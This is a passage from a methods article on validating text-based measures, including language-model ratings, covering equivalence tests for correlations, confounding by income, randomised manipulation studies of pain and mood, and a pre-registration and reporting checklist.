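$$\tanh\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}\pm\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

The logarithm puts the correlation on a scale where its error is roughly normal, and tanh converts the result back. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5 per cent error rate. The table shows four possible results when the smallest relevant correlation is 0.2.

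| Authors | Observed correlation | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | −0.23 to 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.28 | Inconclusive |
| 150 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.21 | −0.09 to 0.18 | Too weak to matter |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.13 | Above zero, but too weak to matter |
| 150 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 0.12 to 0.37 | Above zero, but possibly too weak to matter |

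A correlation cannot pass an equivalence test if the sample is too small for the chosen bounds, because the confidence interval will be too wide even when the observed correlation is exactly zero. Shieh (2021), in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, calculates that bounds of ±0.2 require at least 69 people and bounds of ±0.1 require 272. Bounds of ±0.3 require 32, so a study of 25 language models would be too small even for those generous bounds.

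Shieh proposes a different test that small samples can pass. With 25 people and bounds of ±0.2, passing requires an observed correlation within about 0.02 of zero. The chance of that is about 8 per cent if the true correlation is zero and 5 per cent if it is 0.2, so passing is only weak evidence for zero over 0.2. For an 80 per cent chance of passing when the true correlation is zero, the test needs about 210 people with bounds of ±0.2 and 850 with bounds of ±0.1. If the true correlation is 0.1, it needs nearly 600 people with bounds of ±0.2.

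### Choosing the smallest relevant correlation

The bound should depend on what the score is for. A broker might choose the lowest correlation that would improve decisions enough to pay for the scoring. A researcher might choose the questionnaire's correlation with the same accounts, because a weaker score would add little. The bound applies to the observed correlation, so it has to allow for attenuation. If a true correlation of 0.3 would matter and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, the bound should be about 0.18.

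*Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation study, set its bound at the correlation that the original study had only a 33 per cent chance of detecting. For an original study of 100 people, that would be about 0.15. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the earlier evidence was convincing, but not whether a correlation is useful. The replication tested only one bound because the original study had found a negative correlation and only a negative one was of interest. The forum researcher could also test only one bound, since a negative correlation between risk scores and volatile holdings would not support the score.

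Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the bounds in advance, whatever the method. Otherwise, a researcher can always choose bounds wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as judges, calculated its bounds from the data and claimed only that the data ruled out effects larger than those bounds. It called one result inconclusive because the bound was as wide as ±0.427 standard deviations.

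In the consultation on AI regulation, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found a correlation of 0.03 between text scores and survey ratings for safety among 348 respondents, which gives a 90 per cent interval of about −0.06 to 0.12. If bounds of ±0.2 had been set in advance, that would count as evidence that the correlation was too weak to matter. The correlation of 0.09 between sick days and the score for mental health support would not, because its interval runs from about −0.02 to just above 0.20.

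An equivalence test can show that a correlation is negligible, but not that it is exactly zero. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, point out that an exact zero is a separate claim, which researchers can examine with a Bayes factor, a comparison of how well two hypotheses predicted the data. An equivalence test also does not show which of Cronbach and Meehl's three explanations is right. The correlation may be negligible because the score is poor or because the accounts are poor.

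### When a strong correlation has another cause

If the correlation among the day traders is 0.40, the score predicts behaviour unusually well, but it may do so through income. Richer traders may write differently and also hold more volatile assets because they can afford the losses. If income correlates 0.6 with both the score ($S$) and the holdings ($B$), the correlation that remains between traders with the same income ($I$) is

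$$r_{SB\cdot I}=\frac{r_{SB}-r_{SI}r_{BI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SI}^2)(1-r_{BI}^2)}}=\frac{0.40-0.36}{0.64}\approx0.06.$$

Controlling for income works this well only if the researcher measures it accurately. If the traders' reported income has a reliability of 0.7, its correlations with the score and the holdings fall to about 0.50, and the formula gives 0.20. A reader could easily mistake that for a real relation that remains after controlling for income. Topic and subgroup membership can create the same problem, as with traders who write about cryptocurrencies and also own them.

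A score used only for prediction does not have to measure what it claims to measure. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not need to care whether workers can manipulate blocks, as long as a block test predicts something useful. Similarly, a broker who only wants to forecast holdings can use a score that predicts them because it reflects income, as long as it also predicts them for new customers. But the broker should not call the score risk tolerance or expect it to predict what customers will do after their income changes.

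Cronbach and Meehl prefer dissimilar predictions, which can help to rule out such explanations. Their example is the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the Minnesota personality inventory, which its developers built from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. Professional actors, pupils whose classmates considered them irresponsible, and people who later dropped out of high school also scored relatively high. It is hard to think of a nuisance feature that all these groups share. By contrast, income could explain why a risk score predicts investment in single stocks, options and cryptocurrencies, so predicting all three would add little evidence beyond predicting one.

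Published correlations also tend to be too high, because significant results are more likely to be published. Low and colleagues add that a correlation within one sample does not show that a model can predict outcomes for new people. The researcher should therefore choose the prompt and any weights using one set of authors, then report the correlation for another set.

### Changing the construct by random assignment

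Researchers without behavioural records can try to change the construct in a randomly assigned group and see whether the score changes too. This experiment fits Borsboom's causal account of validity, and it gives stronger evidence than comparing existing groups such as day traders and pension savers, who also differ in age, income and much else. Random assignment leaves such differences to chance.

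Random assignment ensures that $\Delta C$ and $\Delta Z$ in the earlier equation, $\Delta S = a\,\Delta C + b\,\Delta Z$, result from the manipulation or from chance. But the manipulation can still change the nuisance features and make $\Delta Z$ large. If the researcher asks half the authors to write about their boldest investment and half about their safest, the scores will probably differ even if nobody's risk tolerance has changed.

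Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with coaching for intelligence tests. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the higher score is evidence that the test is valid. If only the test score rises, the gain reflects practice at taking tests. A study of text scores likewise needs evidence, independent of the scores, that the construct changed.

### Writing about pain

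*Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses* (Lee, You and Dildine, 2026) studied 91 adults with chronic pain who were taking opioids long term. Pain catastrophizing means dwelling on pain, exaggerating its threat and feeling helpless about it. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to write for ten minutes about their worst flare-up of pain, about a good day, or about whatever came to mind. Four language models then rated the catastrophizing in each text from 0 to 1.

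All four gave higher ratings to the texts about flare-ups. The F statistic in the table compares variation between the three conditions with variation within them, and would be about 1 if the conditions made no difference. The next column converts it into the share of all variation that lies between conditions.

| Measure | F | Variation between conditions | Correlation with human ratings of the text |
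|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5 | 54% | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.7 | 35% | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.0 | 25% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 16% | 0.73 |
| Questionnaire on catastrophizing at the time | 0.2 | Under 1% | Not reported |

Lee and colleagues call the difference between conditions evidence of "discriminant validity", but the usual term is discriminative validity. The difference is weak evidence of it because the instructions for the flare-up condition asked people how bad the pain was and what negative thoughts about pain came to mind. A calm person who followed them would still write a text that sounded like catastrophizing.

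The questionnaire showed no sign that catastrophizing itself had changed. People answered it after holding a hand in 4°C water for up to two minutes, and its questions were about that pain, so a brief effect of the writing may have passed. But people in the flare-up and good-day conditions also repeated a statement that matched their condition, such as "I can't control my pain", during the cold-water test, and this should have prolonged any effect.

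Only Gemini's ratings correlated significantly with the questionnaire, at 0.22, while the others were below 0.19. This does not show that Gemini is the better measure. With 91 people, the 95 per cent interval around 0.22 runs from about 0.02 to 0.41. Pooling the forums strengthened the correlations there, but pooling the conditions weakens them here because the groups differ on the score but not on the questionnaire. A pooled correlation of 0.19 for GPT-4o mini would correspond to about 0.28 within conditions, slightly above Gemini's equivalent of 0.24. Lee and colleagues could have compared the models more clearly by reporting the correlations within each condition.

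All four models' ratings also correlated 0.29 to 0.41 with negative mood. They may reflect general distress more than catastrophizing.

### A church, a shopping mall and a park

In *Language-based affect assessments capture experiment-induced changes beyond rating scales*, Bång, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a better design because everyone answered the same question. They randomly assigned 739 people online to watch a video of a church, a shopping mall or a park in the Swedish city of Malmö, and 153 others to visit one of these places. Before and after the video or visit, people described how they felt in five short phrases and completed the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a 20-item mood questionnaire.

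One language-based score measured how pleasant the phrases were. Bång and colleagues trained it on other people's ratings of single words, so it was not trained to tell the three places apart. In the online sample, the park and mall groups differed by 0.75 standard deviations on this score, compared with 0.39 on PANAS. For the other two pairs of places, the differences were 0.34 and 0.43 on the language score and 0.27 and 0.11 on PANAS.

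PANAS scores also changed differently in the three groups, which is independent evidence that mood changed. The pain study lacked such evidence, so the affect study is much better evidence that a text score responds to the construct it is meant to measure.

It is less clear whether the language score is more sensitive than PANAS. People may have described the place as well as their mood, and the analysis of pleasantness did not remove any words. Someone who wrote "At one with nature" may have received a higher score partly because people rate "nature" as a pleasant word. This would enlarge the difference between the groups without making the score a better measure of mood. PANAS was also a weak comparison because people in the park often described themselves as calm or peaceful, and it has no item for either.

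Bång and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the place directly from people's answers. On new online participants, the best language classifier had an AUC of 0.74 and the best PANAS classifier had 0.72. On people who visited the places, the language classifier scored 0.67 and the PANAS classifier 0.39. The language classifier still scored 0.65 after the strictest removal of words that could reveal the place.

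Bång and colleagues take this as evidence that affect, and not just context, drives the result. The removal makes a simple leak of place names unlikely, but a classifier trained to recognise the place can use any difference in the answers, including ones that have little to do with mood. For example, it confidently assigned "Thinking of those no longer with us" to the church. The pleasantness score is therefore better evidence about affect, even though it separated the groups less well (AUC 0.68 online and 0.63 offline).

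Both studies changed a temporary state. A score that follows a person's mood from one hour to the next may still be poor at telling which of two people is usually happier. For risk tolerance, the researcher could randomly assign authors to read about a market crash or a market boom, then ask everyone how they would invest the same sum. A third group could read a neutral article full of trading terms. If that article raised the risk scores as much as the boom article did, vocabulary would be a more likely explanation than risk tolerance. Authors should also make a small real investment afterwards, as a sign of change that does not depend on their writing.

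### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table pairs patterns of evidence with the claims they permit. More ambitious claims need more evidence, as Lin argues.

| Evidence | Permitted claim | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages differ | The score separates these groups in this kind of text | It measures the construct |
| The gap survives checks for topic, length, style and group cues | Those features do not fully explain the gap | The construct explains the gap |
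| The score agrees with careful human coders within each group | The score describes how the texts sound to readers | It describes what the authors think or do |
| The within-group correlation with behaviour is not significant, and the interval is wide | None | There is no relation |
| The within-group correlation lies inside bounds set in advance | Any relation with this behaviour in this sample is too weak to matter | The score does not measure the construct |
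| The score predicts behaviour within groups, in new data | The score predicts this behaviour in people like these | It does so through the construct |
| The score and an independent measure both move after random assignment, with the topic held constant | The score responds to changes in the construct in this setting | It ranks people on a lasting trait |
| The score predicts several dissimilar behaviours within groups, and tests of the main rival explanations fail to account for this | The score measures this construct in this population | It does so in other populations, languages or kinds of text |

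The last claim should remain provisional, because another explanation that nobody has thought of may also fit the data. A group difference adds to the evidence for that claim but cannot replace the within-group results.

### A reporting checklist

Fixing predictions in advance seems to greatly reduce how often researchers report support for their hypotheses. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which 96 per cent of standard psychology articles reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

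Before looking at the results, the researcher should record:

- the definition of the construct, the population and the claim that the score is meant to support
- the exact prompt, model version and settings, and the rule for turning replies into scores
- the behaviour that the score should predict within each group, the expected direction and size of the correlation, and the smallest correlation that would matter
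- an outcome that the score should not predict, and the rival explanation that it tests
- the sample size, with people rather than posts as the unit, and the reliability expected for both measures
- the result that would count against the score

The published report should then give:

- the correlation and its interval for each group separately, with a graph, before any pooled figure
- the reliability of the score and the behaviour within each group
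- the results of the nuisance checks, and who the authors of the texts were writing for
- the number of refusals, empty texts and "cannot tell" answers in each group, and what happened to them. Only 4 of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed explained how they extracted scores from replies. When Lee and colleagues submitted all their texts in one file, the models gave arbitrary scores to empty ones.
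- the number of texts that human coders checked, and how the researchers chose them. One paper in the same review compared the model with people on only 50 of 68,000 posts.
- every prompt, model, subgroup and outcome that the researchers tried, including the ones that failed
- any change to the score or the theory after the first results, and the new data used to test it
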